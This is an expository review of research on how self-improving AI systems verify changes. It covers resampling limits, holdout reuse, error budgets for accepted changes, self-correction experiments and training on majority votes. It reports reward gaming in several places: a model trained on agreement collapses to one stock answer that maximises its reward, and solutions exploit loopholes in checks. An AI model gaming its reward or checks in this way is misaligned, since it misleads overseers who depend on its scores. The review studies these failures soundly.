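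Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a weak model can't catch up with a strong one by resampling, however many samples it draws, if the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than the weak model's accuracy among answers that pass the check. They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, using the original unit tests as the check and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. The weaker models' passing programs failed the hidden tests more often, and many of these models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor unit tests. The models are old now, but the bound is arithmetic and doesn't depend on them.

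Across a mixture of tasks, resampling can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right. For example, suppose a check has f = 2% and a model is right half the time on easy tasks and 1% of the time on hard ones. The accepted answers are then right 98% of the time on easy tasks and 34% of the time on hard ones. After a few attempts, most accepted answers are for easy tasks, but after thousands, every hard task has an accepted answer too, and two-thirds of the accepted answers to hard tasks are wrong.

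Whether to continue then depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts c, accepting answers is worthwhile only when the share of right ones is above c/(1 + c). With c = 1, accepting answers to the hard tasks in this example does more harm than good. Stroebl and colleagues found in their HumanEval experiment that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they treated computing as free. When the penalty for mistakes was high enough, the best number for a weak model was zero.

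The bound applies to a fixed generator and a fixed check. Feedback that improves later attempts raises p and therefore the bound. Repeating a randomised check on the same candidate can lower f if the runs are independent. Lu points out that this is different from drawing new candidates.

### The best of 1,000 equal variants

A loop that keeps the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 variants of a model and none of them has any real effect. Each variant has a true accuracy of 80%, and each faces its own 1,000 independent test items. The standard error of a score is

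√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is on average about 3.2 standard errors above the mean. The best variant therefore scores about 84%, an apparent gain of 4 points. A single variant tested alone would score that high by luck less than once in a thousand tries, so a paper that reported only the best variant would look convincing.

Most loops score every variant on the same items, so an easy set raises the scores of all the variants and the baseline together. Only items that some variants get right and others get wrong can separate the winner from the rest. If any two variants disagree on 8% of the items, rather than the 32% expected if their results were independent, their results have a correlation of 0.75. This multiplies the illusory gain by √(1 − 0.75), or 0.5, reducing it to about 2 points. The luck that all the variants share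 still shifts the accuracy the loop reports by about 1.1 points either way, though it doesn't affect comparisons between variants.

On 1,000 new items, the winner's score falls back to about 80%, give or take 1.3 points, because the luck that raised its first score does not carry over.

Another remedy is to require a larger gain. If someone chooses all 1,000 variants before seeing any score, a threshold of 4.9 points above 80% keeps the chance of any false success to about 5%. For a million variants, the threshold is only 6.7 points. This calculation fails when later variants depend on earlier scores, as they do in almost any research loop.

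### How a reused test set leaks

Every score gives some information about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how to exploit this in a machine-learning competition where the test has n yes-or-no labels. An attacker submits k lists of random guesses, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote of those lists on each label. Each kept list matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these advantages. The final list beats chance by an amount proportional to √(k/n), though the attacker knows nothing about the task.

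By a rough calculation, 400 random lists are enough to reach about 57% on 4,000 labels. Simply picking the best of the 400 would give about 52%. Either method would score 50% on new labels.

A research loop can do much the same without anyone intending it. It tries a change, keeps it if the score rises, and builds the next change on top, so changes that only happen to suit the test items accumulate along with real improvements. How much trained models overfit in this way is an empirical question.

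New test items for every change would solve the problem, but labelled data is expensive. The alternative is to control what the test reveals.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, put an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data (the "holdout"). The analyst has full access to a separate training set and may submit any function that assigns each item a number from 0 to 1, for instance 1 if a model classifies the item correctly. For each function, Thresholdout does the following:

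1. It computes the function's average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst could already compute that number, and learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with random noise added, and takes one unit from a budget B.
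4. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers *differentially private*, which means that replacing any one holdout item would barely change the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore learns too little about individual items to overfit to them.

The guarantee covers m functions, each of which may depend on all the earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer before the budget runs out is within τ of the true average, provided that the number of holdout items is at least of the order of

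(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The first factor is roughly what m functions chosen in advance would need. The second is how much that requirement grows when the analyst can adapt. Functions that agree on the training and holdout sets use almost none of the budget, so m can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout. Overfitted functions use up the budget, which can grow almost as fast as the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this quadratic limit as a weakness and proposes a mechanism that tests a wider class of hypotheses.

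The constants in the proof are a bigger obstacle in practice. For 1,000 functions, a budget of 10, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 69 million holdout items. A designer with 10,000 items could still run Thresholdout with less noise, and it would probably help, but the theorem would no longer apply.

Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm, SparseValidate. It adds no noise and returns only one bit per question, such as whether a result failed to hold up. If at most B of m answers indicate a failure, there are at most about m^B possible sequences of answers. The chance that an adaptively chosen question gets a misleading answer is then at most m^B times the chance for a question fixed in advance. The Ladder relies on the same kind of counting.

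### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt wanted a leaderboard that stays accurate however many times people submit. Their algorithm, the Ladder, stores the best error rate reported so far. When a submission arrives, the Ladder computes its error on the hidden labels. If this error is lower than the stored one by more than a step size η, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, reports it and stores it as the new best. Otherwise, it reports the old number again.

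An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so the reported number can fall only about 1/η times. Most of the attacker's random lists produce the same answer, which gives the vote little information.

After k submissions on n test items, with a suitable η, the reported best is with high probability within about

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the true error of the best submission, up to a constant factor. No method can guarantee better than the order of √(log k / n). An ordinary leaderboard, which reports every score, can be wrong by the order of √(k/n) under the attack. The Ladder gets its advantage by promising less. It estimates only the best result and says nothing about how bad a rejected submission was.

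The guarantee is again loose, with an explicit bound of about 9 points at 95% confidence for 100,000 test items and 1,000 submissions. Blum and Hardt therefore also offer a version that needs no step size. It compares each new submission with the previous best, item by item, and reports a new score only if the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference. This is a weak significance test, at roughly the 15% level, and the method has no proven guarantee. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, it kept the bias small while the ordinary leaderboard's accuracy fell quickly.

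On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the Ladder and the ordinary leaderboard produced almost the same ranking. Little overfitting had occurred, so the comparison could show that the Ladder does no harm but not that it was needed. An automated loop that makes thousands of submissions would probably overfit more than those contestants did but less than the attacker.

Splitting the work among many agents weakens the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has. A hundred agents that pool their results should share one Ladder instead of having one each.

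### An error budget for successive changes

A self-modifying system has to make a series of decisions, each of which affects what it tries next. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof that Schmidhuber's machine requires with a statistical test. Let α_k be the highest chance that the k-th test accepts a change that brings no improvement. If these chances add up to at most δ, then the chance of ever accepting such a change is also at most δ. One suitable choice is

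α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With an error budget of δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Failed tests also use up the budget, and restarting the system must not reset the test count.

The procedure begins with ordinary development data, which the system may use freely to find a promising candidate. Before using any fresh data, the procedure freezes the candidate, the current system and the scoring rule, and reserves α_k. It then makes paired comparisons of the two systems on the fresh items. If the candidate passes, it replaces the current system.

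One of the tests works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. After each item, the test multiplies the stake by 1 + λX, where X is the candidate's score minus the current system's, a number between −1 and 1, and λ is a fixed fraction below 1. If the candidate is no better on average, the expected stake never grows, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α_k is at most α_k. The system can therefore check the stake after every item and accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 1/α_k, which is 40 for the first test.

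If the measure of success stays the same throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system never gets worse by that measure. Wu and colleagues specify that the fresh data must be a valid sample and that the system must not be able to change the evaluator or the budget accounts. The result does not guarantee that any improvement will pass.

Later tests need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. Under the formula for a simple fixed-size test, an 80% chance of accepting a real gain of 1 point requires about 203,000 paired items on the first attempt and 577,000 on the thousandth. These numbers are large mostly because the gain is small, not because later tests have a stricter threshold.

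In a training run on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the procedure accepted one candidate model and rejected a second despite its apparent gain. The first, trained with a lower learning rate, was right on 3,941 paired draws where the current model was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the current model was right. The second had gained 0.43 points on development data, but on fresh draws the two counts were 401 and 405. This was one run with two decisions, so it can't show how often the procedure makes mistakes.

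In simulations, testing on fresh data seems to have prevented most of the mistakes, while the lifetime budget had mixed results. In 2,000 runs of a numerical task, adopting every change that passed a quick screening led to at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no such mistakes and finished slightly better, but used about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test on fresh data for each change also made no mistakes, with fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine. In a second set of simulations, the budget cut the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But almost all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect, and the system ended up worse because it rejected more of the useful changes.

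### Limiting the share of bad changes

A system can limit the share of accepted changes that are bad, rather than try to avoid every mistake. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) does this with a rule called TRUST. Each accepted change makes the next test a little more lenient, because one mistake among ten accepted changes is a smaller share than one among two. TRUST also reuses validation items, but requires stronger evidence from an item that an earlier round may have used.

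They compared acceptance rules on two language models and three benchmarks, with 200 validation examples and 30 rounds of changes to the models' prompts, memory and workflow.

| Rule | Accepts a change when | Average final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Its validation score is higher | 23.6 |
| PACE | It passes a betting test for that round alone | 22.4 |
| TRUST | It passes a test that limits the share of bad changes | 24.8 |

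On average, 45.6% of the changes the greedy rule accepted brought no improvement on a separate test, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. Yet the greedy rule finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST overall and beat it in two of the six settings. Many of its mistakes must have been small, or later changes made up for them. The separate test had only 300 examples, so some of the changes that looked bad on it may have been harmless.

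Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted almost nothing in this comparison, largely because the validation set was small. With 200 items, the simple fixed-size test would require an observed gain of 19 points on its first attempt.

TRUST's guarantee is also weaker than its results. With the settings in the main experiment, the guarantee is that on average at most 30% of accepted changes lose 10 points or more. This bound assumes a cap on the bias from reused items, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right cap from data.

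### Scrivens's theorem

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether a gate can keep its total risk finite and still accept safe changes forever. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δ_n and a safe one with probability t_n. Meeting both goals requires the sum of the δ_n to be finite and the sum of the t_n to be infinite.

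The theorem concerns gates that look at some features of a proposed change and classify it as safe or unsafe. Safe and unsafe changes have overlapping distributions of these features. If a region of feature space contains very few unsafe changes, it can't contain many safe ones either. Hölder's inequality makes this precise:

t_n ≤ C · δ_n^b

where b is between 0 and 1, and C depends on how different the two distributions are. Suppose δ_n shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, which keeps the total risk finite. Then t_n shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(pb). If the distributions overlap enough to allow a b with pb > 1, the sum of the t_n is finite as well, and the gate eventually stops accepting safe changes. With p = 2 and b = 0.75, for instance, t_n falls like 1/n^1.5.

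The size of the effect is easiest to see when the features follow two normal distributions one standard deviation apart. The third column below gives Scrivens's ceiling on the sum of the t_n when the sum of the δ_n is 1. The last column applies the same formula to a gate that measures each change 16 times independently instead of once, which moves the distributions four standard deviations apart.

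| Steps | Risk allowed per step | Ceiling, one measurement | Ceiling, 16 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 32.7 | about 6,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 87.2 | about 226,000 |

The theorem depends on the assumption that the gate's evidence about each change stays limited. A gate that tests each new change somewhat longer than the last can avoid the theorem's conclusion, and the amount of testing needs to grow only with the logarithm of n. Wu and colleagues reach a matching result from the other direction, showing that a gate with a finite error budget cannot accept infinitely many changes if the strength of the evidence per test has a fixed upper limit. But longer testing helps only if the tests can distinguish harmful changes from safe ones, and they can't if a harmful change behaves well on every test and fails only in use.

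The theorem also depends on how fast the risk shrinks. If δ_n = 1/(n ln² n), the total risk is finite, but δ_n falls too slowly for the theorem to apply, and Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier can then meet both requirements. The ceilings in the table still hold, and they grow without limit as the number of steps rises, though very slowly for a gate with one measurement.

The theorem also assumes that the overlap exists, which may not be true for changes drawn from a discrete set, such as edits to code, or where designers allow only changes from a region they have already verified. Its "utility" counts safe changes, including useless ones, so the theorem isn't really about improvement.

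Scrivens contrasts classifiers with gates that prove a change safe, which have δ_n = 0. In the main example, the starting system is known to be safe by a margin m. If moving the parameters by a distance d changes the behaviour by at most L · d, then every system within a distance m/L is safe, and the gate accepts exactly those systems. The gate can keep accepting changes forever, but the system stays within m/L of the starting point unless someone verifies a new starting point.

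This gate also sorts changes by a simple rule, which a classifier given the same parameters could use. The theorem does not apply to this gate because the region it accepts contains safe changes and no unsafe ones, and the theorem's overlap assumption excludes such regions. The difference between the two kinds of gate therefore comes more from the information available to them and whether a proof backs the rule than from any limit on classification itself.

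The evidence that this works for language models is thin. Scrivens tried it on GPT-2, with 147,456 adjustable parameters, and defined "safe" as a prediction error (perplexity) below twice its starting value. All 50 changes tested inside the accepted region were safe, but 50 successes can't rule out a failure rate of 5%. Scrivens also estimated the constant L from random probes rather than proving a bound. With the reported margin of 16.31 and L = 0.168, the formula gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. The test is therefore weak evidence that the formula's own region would have been safe.

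A system can also drop the requirement that total risk be finite, as TRUST does when it limits only the share of bad changes. The number of bad changes may then grow without limit, as long as the number of good ones grows too. That seems reasonable if a bad change lowers accuracy by a point and a later change can restore it, but it would be a poor rule for changes that could disable the gate.

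## Experiments comparing self-assessment with an outside check

The formulas so far take a check's error rates as given. When a model checks its own work, those rates have to be measured in experiments. Experimenters usually give the model problems with known answers but hide the answers from it. They then compare how well the model does when it checks its own work with how well it does when a program or an answer key checks it.

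### Asking a model to review its answer

Several studies in 2023 reported that language models could find and fix their own mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the largest gains came from using the answer key. In these studies, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again. The process stopped as soon as the answer matched the key, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds with the key, and then without it, when the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

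| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, key decides when to stop | Two rounds, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, multiple choice | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Access to the answer key could alone explain most of GPT-3.5's gain on the multiple-choice questions, which have five options each. A program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option, up to twice, would correct half of them and reach 87.9% accuracy.

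Without the answer key, a review can fix wrong answers but also spoil right ones, and a good model has more right answers to spoil. GPT-4 began with 191 right answers to 200 maths problems, so spoiling one right answer in 21 would cancel out fixing all nine wrong ones. After two rounds of review, it had 178 right. *one axis no brake* points out that changing an answer does harm exactly when the answer was right, so a rule that blocks harmful changes must distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Across six families of models, the signals available for doing this had an AUROC of about 0.64 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

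Other reported gains also had simpler explanations. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated the maths problems for two rounds, they produced nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2%. On a writing task, self-correction had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 in the original study, but the first prompt described the task less fully than the later ones. When Huang and colleagues used a better first prompt, the first response scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

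The harm depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on the maths problems when asked to verify its answer and explain. The experiments are therefore better evidence that self-review did not help these models than that it always hurts.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose answers a short program can check. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld was the same task with disguised names. GPT-4 proposed an answer and judged it in a separate query, repeating this until it accepted an answer or reached 15 rounds. In other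 versions, a program judged the answers instead.

| Task (100 problems each) | First answer | GPT-4 judges | Program judges, says only right or wrong | Program judges up to 15 fresh attempts | Right answers that GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 97.1% |

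In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and went on to propose worse ones. Blocksworld is the exception, which may be because 40% of GPT-4's initial answers there were right, compared with 5% in the Game of 24. GPT-4 accepted 18.6% of wrong answers in Blocksworld and only 10.4% in the Game of 24. But if those error rates hold in the first round, the formula for accepted candidates implies that about 75% of the first-round answers it accepted in Blocksworld were right, compared with 29% in the Game of 24.

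New attempts without feedback did about as well as attempts with feedback, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the program's ability to recognise a right answer. Blocksworld again differed, because telling GPT-4 the first step at which its plan failed raised its score from 60% to 87%.

### Choosing among eight answers

The models tested in these experiments are now outdated. Companies train current *reasoning models* to write out long working before they answer, and this often includes rechecking a step or starting again. Some self-correction therefore happens inside what the older experiments would count as the first answer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new system now bases its critique on an outside signal, such as running code or looking up a source.

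In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how well models answered problems and verified answers during training. They found that getting better at answering did not make a model correspondingly better at verifying its answers, even on the same task.

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested how well models pick a correct solution from their own attempts, using 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem and then chose one. At least one of the eight was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a right one on only 41.9%, a gap Jain calls the self-verification cliff. By Jain's measure, the model recovered 36% of the possible gain from writing eight solutions instead of one, which implies that a single solution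 was right about 35% of the time. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Choosing the most common answer did not close the gap.

Self-selection thus seems to have raised the score about 7 points above that of a single attempt, but left it about 13 points below the 54.7% achievable with a judge that never misses a right solution. Any imperfect check would also fall somewhat short of 54.7%.

The evidence comparing outside verifiers is weaker. A stronger model from another family improved selection by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. On 86 problems, those are net changes of three and two problems. Even if only three choices changed, all for the better, chance alone would make all three go in the same direction one time in four. Jain also concludes that the cliff widens as models improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

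A larger test also suggests that another model's judgement helps. On 1,574 questions about videos, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports 87.2% accuracy when a different model chose the answer and 79.2% when the most common answer was used. This was the largest gain on any of its benchmarks. But a strong verifier may be solving the problem itself instead of checking the candidate answers, in which case it wouldn't help with problems it can't solve.

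One reason to have a different model check an answer is that it may make different mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were consistently higher when the judge had produced it, even after adjusting for some models accepting more answers overall and some writing more convincing errors. A fresh conversation is therefore not enough to prevent this bias.

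### Ten rounds of self-critique

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) tested repeated self-review by asking three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to improve their own output ten times on tasks in arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection. Half of the 144 sequences had no outside input, and the rest received one outside check, such as a calculation or a fact, at the third round.

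Without outside input, the models revised their text less and less. The average edit distance between successive versions, roughly the share of the text that changed, fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. After the outside check, it rose from 0.148 to 0.190, or 28%. DeVilling concludes that revision through self-critique without evidence approaches a standstill, and that a little outside input restarts it.

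The main measure can't support all of that, because a text should stop changing once it is right, and a model that has just received a new fact will probably rewrite something whether or not the rewrite is an improvement. Accuracy is more relevant, and on the arithmetic and coding tasks it stayed level or fell slightly over the unaided rounds. DeVilling gives no figures for this, and no comparable result for the sequences with the outside check. The study is therefore decent evidence that unaided rewriting soon becomes repetitive in small models, but weak evidence that one outside check improves the answers.

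DeVilling's theoretical claim that a model can't learn anything by rereading its own output is also too strong. A person who carefully repeats a long multiplication can find a mistake without any new evidence.

### Training on accepted answers

In all these experiments, the model stays the same. A check can have a larger effect if its results are used to change the model, and researchers have three main ways to do this.

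*Filtered self-training* is the simplest method. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a check discards those with the wrong final answer, and the model trains on the rest. The improved model then repeats the process. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an early version called STaR, which also gives the model the right answer to a problem it failed and asks for reasoning that leads to that answer. The check covers only the final answer, so bad reasoning can pass. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but gives the correct answer, 1/4.

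*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* also learns from the failures. For each problem:

1. The model writes a group of solutions, say 16.
2. The check gives each right solution a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each reward. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so a right solution scores +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
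4. The program adjusts the model to make solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, with larger adjustments for larger scores.

If all 16 solutions are right or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the check has a loophole, solutions that exploit it earn the same reward as right ones.

In the third way, *self-play*, the model also writes the problems. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), in which a model writes coding problems of suitable difficulty, solves them, and trains on the results with verifiable rewards. A program that runs code checks the solutions. For instance, if the task is to predict what a short program will print, the checker runs it and compares the output with the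 prediction. This is an external check on the answers but not on the choice of problems, so the model's skill at its own problems may not carry over to problems written by others.

### Rewarding agreement

All of these methods need a way to recognise a right answer. Shafayat and colleagues tested a substitute that needs no answer key. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and gave a reward of 1 to each solution whose answer matched the most common one. The rest of the training was ordinary reinforcement learning.

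This worked well at first. After training on either of two sets of competition problems, the model scored about as well on new competition problems as a model trained with the true answers, and at its peak it scored roughly twice as high as the untrained model. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it improved at the usual pace for about 400 to 600 steps and then got worse, while the model trained with true answers kept improving. Training for more than two passes through one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse.

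After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximized its reward, because 32 identical answers always agree. The reward rose sharply just as accuracy fell.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single problem, rewarding the model's most likely answer drives the probability of that answer towards 1, whether it is right or wrong. By that reasoning, training on a majority vote can only make the model more confident in the answers it already tends to give, so the early gains on new problems need another explanation.

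*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why a wrong majority answer does little harm by itself. Each training step combines adjustments from many problems, and at practical batch sizes, a problem's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The harm depends on whether the wrong answers to different problems push the model in the same direction.

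Random errors don't. Suppose a faulty key flips each reward with probability ε. The expected reward for a solution whose true reward is r is then

ε + (1 − 2ε)r

Subtracting the group average removes the first ε and leaves the correct adjustment multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of rewards flipped, the average adjustment is 40% of its normal size but points the same way. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this on a small model. When they instead flipped the same share of rewards by a single rule, punishing the longest correct solutions and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the adjustment no longer pointed in the right direction.

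Errors in majority votes resembled random errors. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the expected adjustment to the model from majority votes pointed the same way as the expected adjustment from true answers, within the measurement error. In one model's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the 256 problems. By the usual linear approximation, the combined adjustment from majority votes still made right answers more likely on 82% of those 76 problems.

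This result concerns only the direction of a single step, so a long run can still go wrong. In Wilson and colleagues' own comparison, training on true answers finished ahead. They also expect majority votes to fail where many problems share an error, such as a widespread misconception, or where training returns to the same problems until their errors add up. The collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment fits this account, since the model gave one stock answer to every problem and so repeated the same error across them.

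Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, and 1% of the DAPO data was enough for this. The second used fixed majority answers from the original model, which made training more stable with similar performance. The last used only the easiest third of the problems, which can be identified by how often the model's answers agree with each other. It delayed the collapse and gave results comparable to training on the whole set with true answers.

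### The generation–verification gap

Whether a model can improve by judging its own answers depends on how much that judgement adds. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this quantity the *generation–verification gap*. In the simplest case it is

gap = accuracy of the answers the verifier keeps − accuracy of all the answers

For a single question, the first term of the gap is the share of right results among those kept, which the earlier formula gives. If the model is right half the time and accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, 60% of the kept answers are right, so the gap is 10 points. If it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero, however good the model is at answering.

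To measure the gap, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from a model and had the same model judge each answer once. The model either gave the probability that the answer was correct or reasoned about it and gave a score out of ten. The most common score was ten for every model.

The results depended on the task as well as the model:

- On school and competition mathematics, medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before judging. Very small models had no gap, or a negative one, with nearly every method. As a share of the possible improvement, the gap grew with the computing power used in training.
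- On 3,610 factual questions, the gap was below 1 point for every model, although the largest answered 41% correctly. Checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as recalling it.
- On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a substantial gap. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8%, and filtering raised that by 17 points, to about 26%. Smaller models gained nothing, although checking a finished sudoku is easy in principle.

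The sudoku result undermines a common argument for self-assessment, that checking a solution is easier than finding one. This is true for a program, but a language model still has to carry out the check correctly, and the smaller models apparently couldn't.

Different methods of judging made somewhat different mistakes, so combining them helped. For Qwen-2 72B, three methods used separately gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7. Replacing the judge with a more capable model widened the gap, while a more capable generator narrowed it because its errors were harder to detect.

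Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle of answering, judging and retraining. On school mathematics, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds for every model size they tried. Some of the apparent improvement in the first round came from the models learning to format answers as required, so a rise in benchmark accuracy after self-training can be misleading.

The gap is still an imperfect guide to what training can achieve, because it is calculated separately for each question. Wilson and colleagues found that during training, the majority answer on new problems changed from wrong to right about three times as often as it would through fresh sampling alone, so learning from one problem evidently helped with others.

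### Model collapse and filtering

Training on a model's own output can also cause rare methods to disappear. Suppose 1% of the solutions in a data set use an unusual method, and each generation of a model learns only from 100 samples of the previous generation's output. The chance that the first 100 samples don't include the unusual method is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, no later generation can learn it from the samples. Errors can also pass from one generation to the next and accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues described this degradation in 2024 as *model collapse*.

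The usual remedies are to mix in other data and to filter the output. Feng and colleagues argued in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that scaling up with synthetic data requires verification, and Song and colleagues consider a reliable verifier one of the most effective protections. A filter can stop wrong answers from accumulating, but it can't restore correct answers that the model no longer produces. In the example above, a perfect filter would accept both the common method and the unusual one, but the unusual one could still disappear by chance.

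Song and colleagues saw a loss of variety over their repeated cycles of retraining. They counted how many questions had at least one right answer among k attempts. With each round, this number rose for small k but fell for large k, which means the retrained models were more likely to be right within a few attempts but less likely to find a rare solution in many. The model filtered its own answers in this experiment and may have rejected rare ones that were right, so the result does not show how much variety would remain if a proof checker or a good test suite did the filtering.

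The collapse under majority voting differs from model collapse because it came from the model learning to maximise a faulty reward, and model collapse can happen without any reward. Shafayat and colleagues say it is still unclear how far earlier findings on model collapse apply to reinforcement learning.

### Where self-assessment still helps

*VeriHarness* (2026) lists four advantages a model has when it checks finished work instead of writing it. First, it can compare several attempts and find disagreements that a single attempt would hide. Second, it can concentrate on one claim at a time. Third, it can look up a source or repeat a calculation to settle that claim. Fourth, it can follow a list of checks that people wrote or that were based on earlier failures. The first two are benefits of self-assessment, but the last two bring in evidence from outside the model, so any improvement from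 them partly supports external checks.

Unaided checking also seems to work better when the requirements are explicit. In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu report that self-correction retains some value for revisiting explicit constraints, in contrast to open-ended reasoning. Checking that a text contains every required word is one such task.

Training can also improve the checker. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that teaching a model to verify its own answers improved its reasoning, and DeepSeekMath-V2 relies on a trained verifier for mathematical proofs. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a model learned to predict what a program would output, then ranked candidate programs by their predicted test results. The chosen programs were only slightly worse than those chosen by running the tests. A separate model trained only for prediction did better than one that also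 had to write the programs. Predicting test results could be useful where running code is slow or dangerous, provided that someone has compared the predictions with real runs.

All of these experiments needed an answer key to measure accuracy, even those that hid it from the model. Their problems were also short, and people had chosen them and established that they had answers. An open research question has no key, so the remedy for collapse that worked with 1% of the DAPO answers is unavailable. The share of correct candidates may also be far lower than the roughly 35% in the AIME experiment, which would call for a stricter check. If a research loop rewarded agreement among its own conclusions, its accuracy could peak and then fall without anyone noticing, because the only visible score, agreement, would still be rising.

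## Experiments on optimising against a check

Agreement among a model's own answers is a weak check, but stronger checks have flaws too. A loop that uses a check to select from many candidates, or trains a model on the check's results, moves towards whatever scores highly, including candidates that the check scores wrongly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

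### How a score can rise without quality

One cause is noise. Suppose a score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed. For a candidate that scores s points above average, the expected true quality is above average by

s · Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

If the error varies as much as the quality, half the apparent gain is real. If quality doesn't vary at all, none of the gain is real, as in the earlier example of choosing the best of 1,000 equal variants. Under these assumptions, more selection makes the loop overestimate its gains but never makes the chosen candidates worse.

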